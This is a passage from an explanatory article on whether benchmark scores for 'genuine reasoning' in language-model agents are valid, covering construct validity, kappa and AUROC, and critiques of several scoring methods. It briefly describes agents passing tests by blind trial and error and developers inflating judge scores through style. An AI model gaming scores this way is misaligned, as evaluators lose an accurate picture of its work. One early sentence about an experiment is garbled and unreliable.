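# Validating scores that claim to measure genuine reasoning in language-model agents

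## What the scores claim to measure and how the claim is checked

A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, that works through a task over several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Developers mostly grade agents by outcome, such as whether the code passes its tests or the answer matches the key. Researchers have also built scores meant to show whether the agent reasoned its way to the result or got there by recall, luck or a shortcut, which the outcome alone doesn't reveal. Such a score is a proxy measure for a property that nobody can observe directly, so its value depends on the evidence linking it to that property.

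Suppose two agents receive the same program, which fails a test because it reads 3 April as 4 March. One agent reads the error message, traces the bad date to the function that parses it, corrects the order of day and month, and reruns the test. The other edits a line, reruns the test, undoes the edit and tries another line, until its nineteenth attempt passes. Both get full marks. The score depends only on the final state of the program, so computing it more carefully would not distinguish the two runs. The runs differ in their trajectories, the full records of what each agent observed, wrote and did. This difference would affect the results as soon as both agents met a similar fault with no test to rerun.

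Training rewards, the numbers developers use to reinforce a model's behaviour, have the same defect. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* reports an experiment on *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026)

The central complaint is that rewards follow the answer and neglect the steps. The experimenters sorted model-written solutions into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether the steps were right. A solver or a code run checked the answers, and human raters with checking tools judged the steps. Existing rewards correlated far more strongly with the correctness of the answer than with that of the steps. Solutions with a right answer but wrong steps earned about as much reward as fully correct ones, and solutions with right steps but a wrong answer earned about as little as those that were wrong throughout.

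An easy fix is to count attempts. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) scores agents on unfamiliar puzzle games by the number of moves they need, partly to penalize brute force. This would lower the score of the agent that made nineteen edits. But the count excludes reasoning steps and retries inside the model, so an agent that tries out guesses internally and then acts once still scores well.

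Most other scores are based on what the model writes. A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model produces before its answer or action, and one such text is called a trace. Two kinds of automatic grader read traces. One is a judge, which is a language model prompted to grade another model's output. The grading prompt in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) is typical. It tells the judge to decide whether the steps follow from each other, whether the model tests several hypotheses, and whether it corrects itself. It also lists reaching the correct conclusion under "reasoning quality", so any total that includes this item will track the pass mark partly by construction.

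A process reward model is trained to score each step of a written solution. According to Lee and Hockenmaier's (2025) survey of such methods, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, it is usually a language model with a small added component that outputs a number. Some developers train it on steps that annotators have marked right or wrong. Others train it on estimates of how likely a solution is to reach a correct answer from a given step. A model trained on these estimates learns to favour steps that tend to lead to correct answers, even though the steps themselves may be wrong.

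### Three meanings of genuine reasoning

The field has no settled definition of reasoning. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) cites one survey that defines it both as a cognitive process that uses evidence and logic and as systematic thinking from evidence and past experience, then divides it into formal and informal kinds. These definitions don't specify what an engineer should count, and the scores are meant to measure three different properties.

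One thing these scores claim to measure is success that carries over to new problems. In 2019 François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, proposed defining general intelligence as efficiently acquiring new skills and solving problems that nobody had designed or trained the system to solve. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) bases its benchmark on that definition. The philosophical essay *Language and Thought* (2025) uses a weaker standard, under which a system succeeds at general reasoning if it regularly makes reasonably good inferences across many domains by more than memorization. According to the essay, GPT-4 already met that standard. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) also focuses on generalization, but it distinguishes generalizing from similar inputs to similar outputs, which it calls pattern recognition, from the kind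 of generalization that reasoning models show.

An advantage of this meaning is that reasoning can be tested without looking inside the network or trusting what it writes. But it is hard to guarantee that a problem is new. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's trace used the correct number-to-colour code for ARC puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the code. Its training had evidently included many puzzles in that format. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) raises an objection of principle, arguing that models absorb statistical correlations and produce words by learned probabilities, which creates a convincing illusion of inference. This objection is about process, so more successes cannot answer it, but someone who defines reasoning by success need not accept it.

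A second property is the soundness of the written steps. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that evaluators should grade these steps, based on a definition of reasoning as search. A system starts from an input x and moves through states, s_t = f_t(s_{t−1}), choosing each operation f_t based on its current state. It stops at the first step k where a test H(x, s_k) succeeds, so the steps and their number depend on the problem. A single pass through a standard network has fixed depth and struggles with arbitrarily long searches. The paper concludes that the variable part of the work has to run through intermediate text, which is why it wants that text graded. It distinguishes reasoning from memorization, which is near-exact replay, and from what it calls comprehension, where a learned association is enough to pick the right option.

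What makes a step sound is a further question, and Lee and Hockenmaier found the terminology in disarray. They sort the criteria into four:

| Criterion | What it requires of a step | A step that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | It agrees with the question and any supplied documents | Dating Einstein's death to 1965 when the question gives 1955 |
| Validity | It follows from earlier steps without error | "Born in 1879, died aged 76, so he died in 1965" |
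| Coherence | Earlier steps supply what it uses | "Next, add 42 to 16", when nothing has produced 42 |
| Utility | It helps to reach the right answer | Making 24 from 4, 5, 6 and 7 by starting with 4 + 5 = 9, a correct sum after which 24 is out of reach |

The step in the last row is valid but useless, so a single score for "step quality" can mislead. Graders trained for one criterion may also do poorly on another.

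The remaining property is an internal process on which the answer depends. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) argues that researchers should by default study the network's hidden states, the internal values that carry its partial conclusions, and treat the written trace as an incomplete report of them. Wang tests this view against two rivals, that the model reasons through the written text itself and that more text helps simply by allowing more computation. If the model reasons through the text, altering a step should alter the answer. If the gain comes from extra computation, meaningless filler should help almost as much as real steps, and on some tasks filler does preserve much of the gain. If the reasoning happens in hidden states, researchers should be able to predict from them whether an answer will be correct before the text reaches it, and to improve answers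 by adjusting those states directly. Wang collects experiments showing both.

Wang concedes that not all of those experiments held the amount of computation fixed, and offers the conclusion as a working default. Wang also makes an exception, relevant to agents, for tasks that force the model to work through explicit plans and tool calls. In those tasks, the reasoning may really take place in the written record.

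Other researchers test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning by deleting steps from it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) defines necessity as the extent to which removing a step changes the answer, and sufficiency as the extent to which one step alone recovers it. The score is necessity × (1 − sufficiency), so 0 means the text is decorative and 1 means the answer needs the whole chain. OpenAI's o4-mini showed 74–88% necessity and at most 2% sufficiency on five of six question-answering and classification tasks. General-purpose models scored 0.03 or less. On the sixth task, a set of medical questions, o4-mini answered every question correctly but its necessity fell to 24%, which the paper attributes to short traces with fewer separable steps. The test can also make careful work look decorative, because if a model checks a result twice, deleting either check doesn't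 change the answer.

So a system can have one of these properties and lack another. General-purpose models can answer correctly while their written steps have no detectable effect on the answer. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark of step errors in which invalid traces with correct answers were easy to find on hard problems, reaching 51.8% on a set of olympiad-level mathematics. In near misses, the steps are good but the answer is wrong. The agent with nineteen edits could still write a tidy diagnosis afterwards. A "reasoning score" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper reporting it names the property it is meant to measure.

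### Evidence that a score measures its target

Psychologists faced this problem long ago with traits such as anxiety. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes what an investigator can do when no single criterion, meaning an independent standard to check the test against, is fully adequate. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its target property. In the paper's example, test X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. This correlation might reflect anxiety or academic ambition. X also correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim, so ambition looks like a poor explanation.

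By the same logic, four kinds of evidence can support a reasoning score. Researchers use the labels for them loosely, and Cronbach and Meehl treat prediction as a type of criterion evidence.

- **Convergent evidence:** the score rises and falls with measures that theory links to the target. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, gives working memory as the example. A model with excellent reasoning scores and very poor working memory would be a warning that something is off.
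- **Discriminant evidence:** the score does not follow things it should be independent of. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, shows how this fails. When researchers extract underlying "capabilities" from many benchmark results with standard factor models, the main factor often turns out to stand for model size.
- **Criterion evidence:** the score matches an outside standard that somebody cares about. Freiesleben imagines a firm that picks a model for filling in tax forms by its reasoning score, and that ought first to check whether the score goes with skill at tax forms.
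- **Predictive evidence:** the score forecasts results that nobody used in building it. Kearns estimated capabilities from some benchmark tasks and tested how well they predicted scores on tasks held back from the fit.

Researchers usually check reasoning scores against human ratings or task success, but these criteria need checking too. Cronbach and Meehl warned that a criterion may be no more valid than the test. Early thermometers had to agree roughly with people's sense of hot and cold, but once they proved more consistent than touch, nobody used touch to correct them. Similarly, a reasoning score that disagrees with human raters might be the better measure, but its builders would need other evidence to show this, because disagreement alone doesn't support the score.

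Theorists disagree about how all this evidence fits together. On the nomological account, which goes back to Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of tested relations. Freiesleben recommends this approach for language models. Researchers first write down the network by specifying which tasks make up reasoning and which other abilities should or should not correlate with it. They then build and check a test for each task, combine the results into a weighted reasoning score, and compare the correlations across many models with those the network predicts. A mismatch means that either the tests or the network needs revision. The data can't show which, but Freiesleben would suspect the tests first.

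The starting network comes from research on human abilities and may not fit a language model at all. Freiesleben accepts this risk, partly because readers will understand "reasoning" in its human sense whatever the engineers intend.

The inferential account of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane starts from how a score is used. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treats validation as an argument that states what someone wants to conclude from a score, lists the assumptions behind that conclusion, and checks each one. A score might therefore be valid for ranking two models but invalid as a training reward, because training reinforces any behavior that raises the score. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, sets out Messick's five sources of evidence: the content of the items, the process behind the responses, the internal structure of the scores, their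 relations to other variables, and the consequences of using them. Evidence about the response process bears most directly on the claim that an answer depends on an internal process, which a correlation with human ratings can't settle.

Freiesleben objects that the inferential account applies the concept of validity so broadly that it gives little help in defining "reasoning". The objection is fair, but Kane also held that claims about theoretical constructs usually need the support of a network of theoretical relations, so the inferential and network accounts conflict less than their names suggest. A new score needs such a network to define what it measures and a stated use to determine how much evidence is enough.

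### What benchmark builders do in practice

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how far published benchmarks meet such standards. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, narrowed these to 2,189 by keyword, screened them with a language model, and had 29 expert reviewers code the remaining 445. Reasoning was among the most common subjects, accounting for 18.5% of the benchmarks. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

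Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity. This is a loose count, because it includes papers that only argued their tasks were realistic. About a third (35.2%) compared their benchmark with similar ones.

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K as their worked case. It is a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems that developers long used to report progress in reasoning. They find it generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but say that contamination, meaning test items leaking into training data, has probably inflated scores over time. They also ask for more clarity when people extend the result to "logical reasoning". The review covers conference papers only through 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it offers little evidence about the newest agent evaluations.

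### Agreement and correlation statistics

When two people, or a person and a judge, label the same traces, the obvious statistic is the share of labels on which they agree. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random, in the same proportions they actually used. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. Fleiss' kappa extends this to more than two raters. It defines p_o as the average share of rater pairs that agree on an item, and computes p_e from the overall frequency of each label.

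The correction matters most when one label dominates. Suppose two raters mark 100 traces as sound or unsound:

| | Rater B: sound | Rater B: unsound |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: sound** | 90 | 5 |
| **Rater A: unsound** | 5 | 0 |

The two raters agree on 90% of the traces. But each calls 95% of them sound, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. The raters never agreed that a trace was unsound, and finding the unsound traces was presumably the purpose of the rating. If each rater had called half the traces unsound and they had still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.80.

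The choice of coefficient also matters. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers for Bean and colleagues, their mean kappa was 0.524 on the Brennan–Prediger version, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels. For the same labels in the table above, that version gives 0.80 instead of −0.05.

An average agreement score can hide weak agreement on rare categories. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that its automatic labels for reasoning steps agreed with experts' labels with a kappa of 0.811 when micro-averaged and 0.594 when macro-averaged. A micro-average normally pools all the decisions, while a macro-average gives each category equal weight, so the gap suggests weaker agreement on the rarer kinds of step.

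For ratings on a scale, papers often report agreement "within one point". On a five-point scale, two raters choosing at random would agree this closely 52% of the time. A judge that always answers 4 would do so every time if the human raters never scored below 3.

Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's does the same for their ranks. If four models have reasoning scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and human ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4, Spearman's correlation is 1 because the order is identical, but Pearson's is about 0.90 because the last reasoning score jumps while the human ratings rise evenly. Neither detects a constant bias, so a judge that rates every trace exactly two points higher than humans do still correlates perfectly with their ratings.

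AUROC applies when a score has to separate two groups, such as sound and unsound traces. It is the probability that a random member of the group that should score higher outscores a random member of the other group, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. If three sound traces score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two unsound ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the sound trace scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC does not depend on how common each group is, which makes it easy to compare across datasets but also easy to over-interpret. Suppose 10 of 1,000 traces are unsound, and a cut-off catches 9 of them while wrongly flagging a tenth of the sound traces. The detector would have a respectable AUROC, but 99 of the 108 traces it flags would be sound.

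## The Filtered Reasoning Score: rating written reasoning with a judge

Two small language models, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Qwen2.5-Math, each solve 63.6% of the competition problems in the MATH benchmark. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the solutions in which each model was most confident and found a gap of 16.5 points out of 100 in the quality of the written steps. They propose their score for cases like this, where accuracy can't separate two models. It is meant to measure the soundness of written steps, but they also claim it captures reasoning ability that transfers to other benchmarks.

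The evidence comes from nine open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They answered single questions in arithmetic, algebra, competition mathematics, graduate-level science and common sense, and none acted as an agent. Pathak and colleagues expect the score to matter most in long tasks, where a right answer is more likely to be a coincidence, but they leave tests on planning, tool use and code to future work.

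### From sixteen traces to one number

Each model writes 16 traces per problem, with enough randomness that the traces differ. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a probability. Pathak and colleagues estimate the model's confidence in a trace by averaging the lowest 10% of its token probabilities. Most tokens are easy to predict, so an average over the whole trace would obscure the places where the model was uncertain. The measure is crude, because the unlikely tokens include signs of doubt such as "confuse" but also words such as "Okay" that several alternatives could replace equally well.

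They then pool all of a model's traces on a benchmark, rank them by confidence and keep the top 10%. With 100 problems, that leaves 160 traces out of 1,600. Several of these may come from one problem and none from another, so two models are compared on partly different problems. The filter keeps traces from hard problems as well as easy ones. On average, 22.3% of the selected traces came from problems the model solved at most 4 times in 16, and 16.4% from problems it solved every time.

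GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, acts as the judge. It reads the problem, the trace and the correct answer, and rates four qualities from 1 to 5:

| Quality | What the judge looks for | Reasons for a lower rating |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Logical consistency, with no hidden shortcuts | Contradictions, unjustified leaps |
| Utility | Correct steps that help to reach the answer | Wrong calculations, repetition |
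| Coherence | A smooth progression between steps | Missing links, disordered steps |
| Factuality | Statements that fit the facts and the problem | Invented facts, misread conditions |

"Faithfulness" here means internal consistency. Most researchers use the word to mean that the text reflects what produced the answer, which a judge can't establish by reading it.

The score of a trace is the mean of its four ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

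score = (mean rating − 1) / 4

If the judge rates a trace 4, 4, 4 and 2, the mean is 3.5 and the trace's score is (3.5 − 1) / 4 = 0.625. The Filtered Reasoning Score is the average over the selected traces, usually multiplied by 100. To save money, the judge rates a sample of 50 traces from each confidence band. The whole evaluation cost about $12.

### Agreement with people and with other judges

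Ten annotators rated 500 traces on the same four scales. They saw the correct answer but not the ratings from the judge, GPT-4o-mini. Of their 2,000 ratings, 78% fell within one point of the judge's, and the Spearman correlation was 0.73. Two other models rated a further 500 traces. GPT-4o came within one point of GPT-4o-mini 82% of the time and matched it exactly 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from a different company, came within one point 75% of the time and matched exactly 41% of the time.

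Each annotator rated a different 50 traces, so the study doesn't measure agreement between humans, and readers can't tell whether 78% is close to what two careful people would achieve or far below it. The appendices don't report the distribution of ratings, but the published averages allow a rough guess. Before filtering, eight of the nine models scored between 63 and 77, which corresponds to mean ratings of about 3.5 to 4.1. If the human ratings were also concentrated in that range, agreement within one point would be easy to reach.

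The correlation of 0.73 is better evidence, since a judge that always gave the same rating would not correlate with anyone's ratings. But the figure pools nine models of very different quality, right and wrong answers, and four ratings of every trace, so a judge could do fairly well by telling strong models from weak ones. The score requires something closer to ranking two correct solutions by the same model. Testing that would require correlations calculated separately for each model, using only correct answers.

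### How much of the rating is correctness

Since the judge has the correct answer, it could rate the steps by whether the final answer matches. The results show that its ratings were not based only on this. Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-Math were right in only about half of their most confident traces, yet both scored about 74, equivalent to a rating of almost 4. Some correct traces also scored badly. In one, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B was asked to add 11 to the greatest common factor of 6432 and 132. It first found a factor of 4, then 12, wrote that it was confused, repeated the calculation by other methods and gave the right answer, 23. GPT-4o-mini rated this trace 2 on every quality.

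That trace contains an error, but the model found and fixed it. The grading prompt in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* credits a model for correcting itself, so a judge using that prompt might well have preferred this trace to one with no checking, and both judges would be following their instructions correctly.

Correctness still accounts for a good part of the ranking. Across the nine models, accuracy on each model's most confident tenth of traces has a Spearman correlation of 0.53 with the Filtered Reasoning Score, or 0.79 without Phi-4-Reasoning, an odd case discussed below. Ordinary accuracy, measured on one deterministic answer per problem, correlates at only 0.15. Even a perfect judge's ratings would overlap somewhat with correctness, because sound steps tend to lead to right answers. To measure how much of the overlap comes from showing the judge the answer, researchers would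 have to rate the same traces with the answer hidden, or with a false one supplied. Pathak and colleagues report neither test.

Work on other tasks suggests that giving the judge a false reference answer would change its ratings. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) describes cases in which all five models tested gave a fully correct response zero marks because it differed from a false reference solution. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) documents the opposite failure in question answering, where judges depart from a supplied answer that conflicts with what they learned in training.

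There is still a decent case for showing the judge the answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) points out that a model that can't tell whether an answer is right may also be unable to assess the longer argument for it. GPT-4o-mini is a weak model for judging graduate-level science without help. References also make judges agree more often. Average agreement between pairs of judges rose from 76.6% to 81.4% with a reference in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026). But judges that rely on the same reference would agree more often whether or not they had read the reasoning properly.

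Hiding the answer may not help much with stronger judges, because they can work it out. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took mathematics solutions with correct answers and damaged the reasoning by shuffling steps, deleting one, removing a premise from the problem or substituting a circular argument. Nine models graded the damaged solutions, and any grade below full marks counted as correct. Accuracy ranged from 25.2% for OpenAI's o1 to 83.4% for Claude Fable 5. The same models scored above 90% when the answer and the reasoning were both right or both wrong. The researchers also swapped the internal activations for a right answer with those for a wrong one in open models. Many verdicts flipped, so the answer was influencing the grade directly.

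People scored 74.5% on the damaged solutions, but their score isn't quite comparable with the models' because people saw only solutions to grade-school problems, while the models also had harder ones. People were close to chance at spotting a deleted step, perhaps because some readers fill in an obvious step and don't regard its absence as a fault. GPT-4o-mini was not among the nine models, but we would learn more about the Filtered Reasoning Score by testing its ratings this way than by collecting another few hundred agreement figures.

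A judge's agreement with human raters can also look high because they agree about the answer. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, gave a judge and native speakers of eleven languages the same problems, reference answers and model solutions. The judge and the speakers agreed almost perfectly on whether the answer was correct (kappa 0.932), but barely agreed on whether a failed solution had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it (kappa 0.093). Two people agreed with each other on that second question at 0.659, so the category was usable. The low agreement came mostly from the instructions. When Beesetty gave the judge the same wording as the human raters, its agreement with the second group of raters rose to 0.636 on the cases where both gave a definite label.

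Pathak and colleagues had human raters and the judge use the same rating scale, which is a strength. But both the raters and the judge knew the correct answer, and the researchers don't report agreement separately for correct and incorrect traces.

### Four ratings that amount to about two

Faithfulness, utility and coherence correlate with one another at 0.90 to 0.98 across the 54 combinations of model and benchmark. Factuality correlates less strongly with these three, at 0.35 to 0.61. Since all four have equal weight, roughly three quarters of the score measures the same thing.

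The trace rated 4, 4, 4 and 2 scores 0.625, while a trace rated 2, 2, 2 and 5 scores 0.4375. If we first average the three overlapping ratings, then average the result with factuality, the first trace falls to 0.5 and the second rises to 0.625. The order of the two traces depends on how many times the overlapping quality is counted.

This matters less when ranking whole models. Ranking them by faithfulness alone reproduces the full ranking almost exactly (0.994), while factuality alone gives 0.861. Leaving factuality out even makes the score better at predicting results on other benchmarks. Pathak and colleagues keep it because a scientific argument can be perfectly coherent and still rest on an invented fact. That is a good reason to keep factuality, but also a reason to report it separately rather than as part of an average.

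The overlap has at least three possible sources. The definitions themselves overlap, since an unjustified leap lowers faithfulness and a missing link lowers coherence. Good traces may also be good in all three respects. And the judge gives all four ratings in one response, which can produce a halo effect, where an overall impression influences each rating. In a test on student essays, Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found that asking for each rating in a separate call halved the effect, and found no credible evidence that models show it more than trained human raters do. To limit the halo effect, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its language-model judges rate one criterion at a time in its main runs. The same change would be easy to try here.

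Criteria overlap in agent evaluations too. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) scores research agents on five criteria and finds, over 210 attempts, that the criteria probably reflect two or three underlying factors. Its ratings for data integrity and correct execution correlated at 0.74. The correlations in the Filtered Reasoning Score are higher partly because they compare averages over many traces, which cancels out most of the noise in individual ratings. These correlations don't show how well the judge separates the qualities within a single trace.

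### What the score predicts

Pathak and colleagues varied the prompt and the sampling settings to test whether the models' rankings stayed the same. Across four conditions, rankings by the judge's ratings correlated at 0.72, and rankings by accuracy at 0.49. The ratings gave more stable rankings, but the test used the unfiltered version of the score. It also tested reliability rather than validity, since a judge that consistently rated one writing style higher would produce stable rankings too.

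The paper's claim about transfer is weakened by a comparison with accuracy, because the Filtered Reasoning Score predicts accuracy on other benchmarks no better than accuracy does. A model's score on one benchmark correlated with its accuracy on another at 0.416 on average. The same calculation using the paper's published accuracies as the predictor gives about 0.40 for deterministic answers and 0.61 for sampled ones. The score is better at predicting the same model's score on other benchmarks. A model's average score on five benchmarks correlated with its score on the sixth at 0.71, or 0.50 without the two DeepSeek models, which share a training method. This is evidence of a stable trait in the models, at least among the nine tested.

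A further test compared picking a model's most confident trace with picking one at random. Picking the most confident trace raised the reasoning rating by 0.076 on the 0-to-1 scale for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B but lowered it by 0.134 for Phi-4-Reasoning. The Filtered Reasoning Score predicted this gain or loss with a correlation of 0.49, which fell to 0.37 when a judge from another company rated the outcome. Accuracy and the unfiltered ratings did not predict it.

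Part of that result follows from how the two quantities are defined. The gain is the quality of the most confident trace minus the quality of a random one, and the Filtered Reasoning Score is the average quality of the most confident traces, so the score is nearly the same as one of the two terms in the gain it predicts. Pathak and colleagues acknowledge this for a variant that uses only the single most confident trace. It also applies to the main score, though less strongly, and would also explain why the unfiltered ratings fail to predict the gain. The score is still useful to an engineer who plans to show users the most confident of 16 answers, because it directly measures how good those answers are.

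### Comparison with a process reward model

If the judge measures whether steps are sound, its rankings should resemble those of a process reward model. Pathak and colleagues tested this with one such model, Math-Shepherd, on the four mathematical benchmarks. Over all traces, the correlation between Math-Shepherd's ranking of the nine models and the Filtered Reasoning Score was 0.15, which is indistinguishable from zero. On the most confident tenth of traces, it was 0.78.

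They conclude that the filter matters more than the choice of grader, because two quite different graders agree when they read the same confident traces, and a grader that reads unfiltered traces misses what the score captures. On this interpretation, the 0.78 is convergent evidence.

The 0.15 correlation is weaker evidence of disagreement between the graders than it seems, because it compares one grader's ranking on all traces with another's on a selected tenth. Over all six benchmarks, GPT-4o-mini's unfiltered and filtered rankings correlate at only 0.45. The change of traces could therefore explain most of the low figure, even if the two graders agree reasonably well. This part of the objection supports the paper's emphasis on the filter.

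The 0.78 could also arise because both graders track whether the answer is correct, without either assessing the reasoning. It uses the process reward model's score for the last step, by which point the trace has usually stated its answer. Math-Shepherd learned from estimates of whether a step leads to a correct answer, so its last-step score is close to a guess at whether the answer is right. GPT-4o-mini is given the right answer. Comparing the two graders on correct traces alone would help decide between the explanations, though nine models is a small sample.

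### Why the rankings reverse

The paper's most striking results are two changes of place. Qwen2.5-7B is first of nine by accuracy and seventh by Filtered Reasoning Score, while DeepSeek-R1-1.5B goes from eighth to second. Pathak and colleagues take this to show that accuracy hides differences in reasoning. Their appendices make it possible to follow the change in stages:

| Rank among nine models | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Phi-4-Reasoning |
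|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one deterministic answer | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Accuracy, sampled answers | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Accuracy, most confident 10% | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Judge's ratings, no filter | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Filtered Reasoning Score | 7 | 2 | 6 |

Nearly all of the first two models' change in rank comes from sampling and the confidence filter, which both change their accuracy before the judge rates anything. The judge's ratings then move each model by one more place. Without the filter, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B ranks seventh for reasoning quality, so its second place shows that the traces it is most confident in tend to be its better ones, not that it usually reasons well.

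Some of the model's poor accuracy may be due to format. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions with five options, its deterministic answers were right 11.0% of the time, while guessing would give 20%. With sampling, it reached 42.1%. A model that does worse than guessing has probably often failed to finish, or to give its answer in the form the marking program expected.

DeepSeek-R1-1.5B's second place also depends on the cut-off. If the score uses the most confident half of the traces instead of the top tenth, the model drops to sixth and Phi-4-Reasoning climbs from sixth to second. Qwen2.5-7B stays seventh at every cut-off tested in the paper, so its result is more robust than DeepSeek-R1-1.5B's.

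The ratings greatly change the rank of only one model in the table, Phi-4-Reasoning. When asked how many pages a day Frank reads if he finishes a 249-page book in three days, it divided correctly to get 83, then repeated its final answer for about 8,600 characters. Such repetition is very easy to predict, which raises the token probabilities, so the filter selects these traces. The judge rated this one 2 for faithfulness, 1 for utility, 1 for coherence and 5 for factuality, a score of 0.31, even though the repetition did not affect the division.

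In that example the low score reflects a failure to stop. Another trace better supports interpreting the score as a measure of reasoning. On a physics question, the same model gave the right option without deriving it, then fell into the same loop. Pathak and colleagues call the repetition a flaw in the confidence measure that the judge corrects. The judge does penalize the repetition, but it does so by lowering the reasoning score, so the final number doesn't distinguish a missing derivation from a correct one followed by eight thousand characters of repetition. Trimming the text after the first complete answer and rating the traces again would separate the two cases.

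The paper does test whether style explains its results more generally. The score still predicts the gain from confident selection after controls for length, vocabulary variety and repetition, though the correlation falls to 0.31. The paper also warns that the judge may favour reasoning that is easy for it to read. A developer could raise the score without changing how the model solves problems, either by tidying its prose or by making it less confident in its messy traces.

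### Replacing the judge with automatic checks

Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, do not use a judge. Their framework, RQEval, combines six scores: correctness, consistency, robustness to rewording, coherence, efficiency and stability of the written text. They tested it on seven models and 975 questions, again with no agents.

The consistency score is the share of answer pairs that agree when a model answers each question three times. Answers of 8, 8 and 9 contain one matching pair out of three, so they score 0.33. For coherence, a small classifier checks each pair of neighbouring sentences for contradictions, and the score is the share of pairs without one. A five-sentence response has four pairs, so one contradiction gives a score of 0.75.

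These checks take little compute and are easy to reproduce, but they cover much less than a judge does. The coherence check misses irrelevant steps and contradictions between the first sentence and the last. A one-sentence answer scores 1.0. Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, had the highest coherence of the seven models (0.860) and the lowest accuracy (0.426).

Şenol and colleagues did not compare the coherence score with human ratings, and they cite earlier work in which the highest correlation between classifiers of this type and human judgement was 0.453. They treat the score's lack of correlation with the other five scores as discriminant evidence. Random numbers would also be uncorrelated with those scores, so the coherence score also needs to correlate with another measure of coherence, such as human ratings.

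Consistency has the reverse problem and correlates with correctness at 0.928. In an earlier version of the framework, it looked like a separate quality because the program compared whole responses and counted a reworded answer as a different one. Much of this apparent independence disappeared once the program compared only final answers. The combined score hardly depends on how its parts are weighted. Six of the seven weightings rank the models the same way, and the exception gives half the weight to efficiency.

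## AgentLens: comparing a coding agent's steps with known solutions

The Filtered Reasoning Score and RQEval rate text that a model writes in answer to a single question, but a coding agent's trajectory consists mostly of actions such as searching files, editing them and running tests. In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) score these actions by comparing each run with other runs that solved the same task. They call a successful run a "Lucky Pass" if its process scores poorly.

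Sahoo and colleagues took their tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems based on real issues in open-source Python projects. The agent receives the code and a description of the issue, and it passes if its change satisfies tests it never sees. The researchers collected 2,614 runs on 60 of these tasks from eight models, all working through OpenHands, an open-source program that lets a model read files, edit them and run commands. They analyzed the 47 tasks with at least five passing runs, which left 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed.

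The property AgentLens is meant to measure is closest to the soundness of steps, except that the steps are actions. AgentLens records that an agent stopped to think, but doesn't assess what the agent wrote while thinking or check whether its edits are correct.

### Labelling actions and merging runs

AgentLens first turns the log into a sequence of steps, recording each step's tool, file and affected lines and giving it one of four labels. Exploration covers reading and searching, and implementation covers edits to source files. Verification includes running tests and rereading a file the agent has edited. Orchestration covers bookkeeping and thinking.

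Fixed rules label each step based on the tool's name, the command and what the agent has already done, without using a language model. Labeling steps by tool name alone puts 70–80% of them in one category, because agents do so much in the terminal. A text search always counts as exploration, while opening a test file counts as exploration before the first edit and can count as verification after it.

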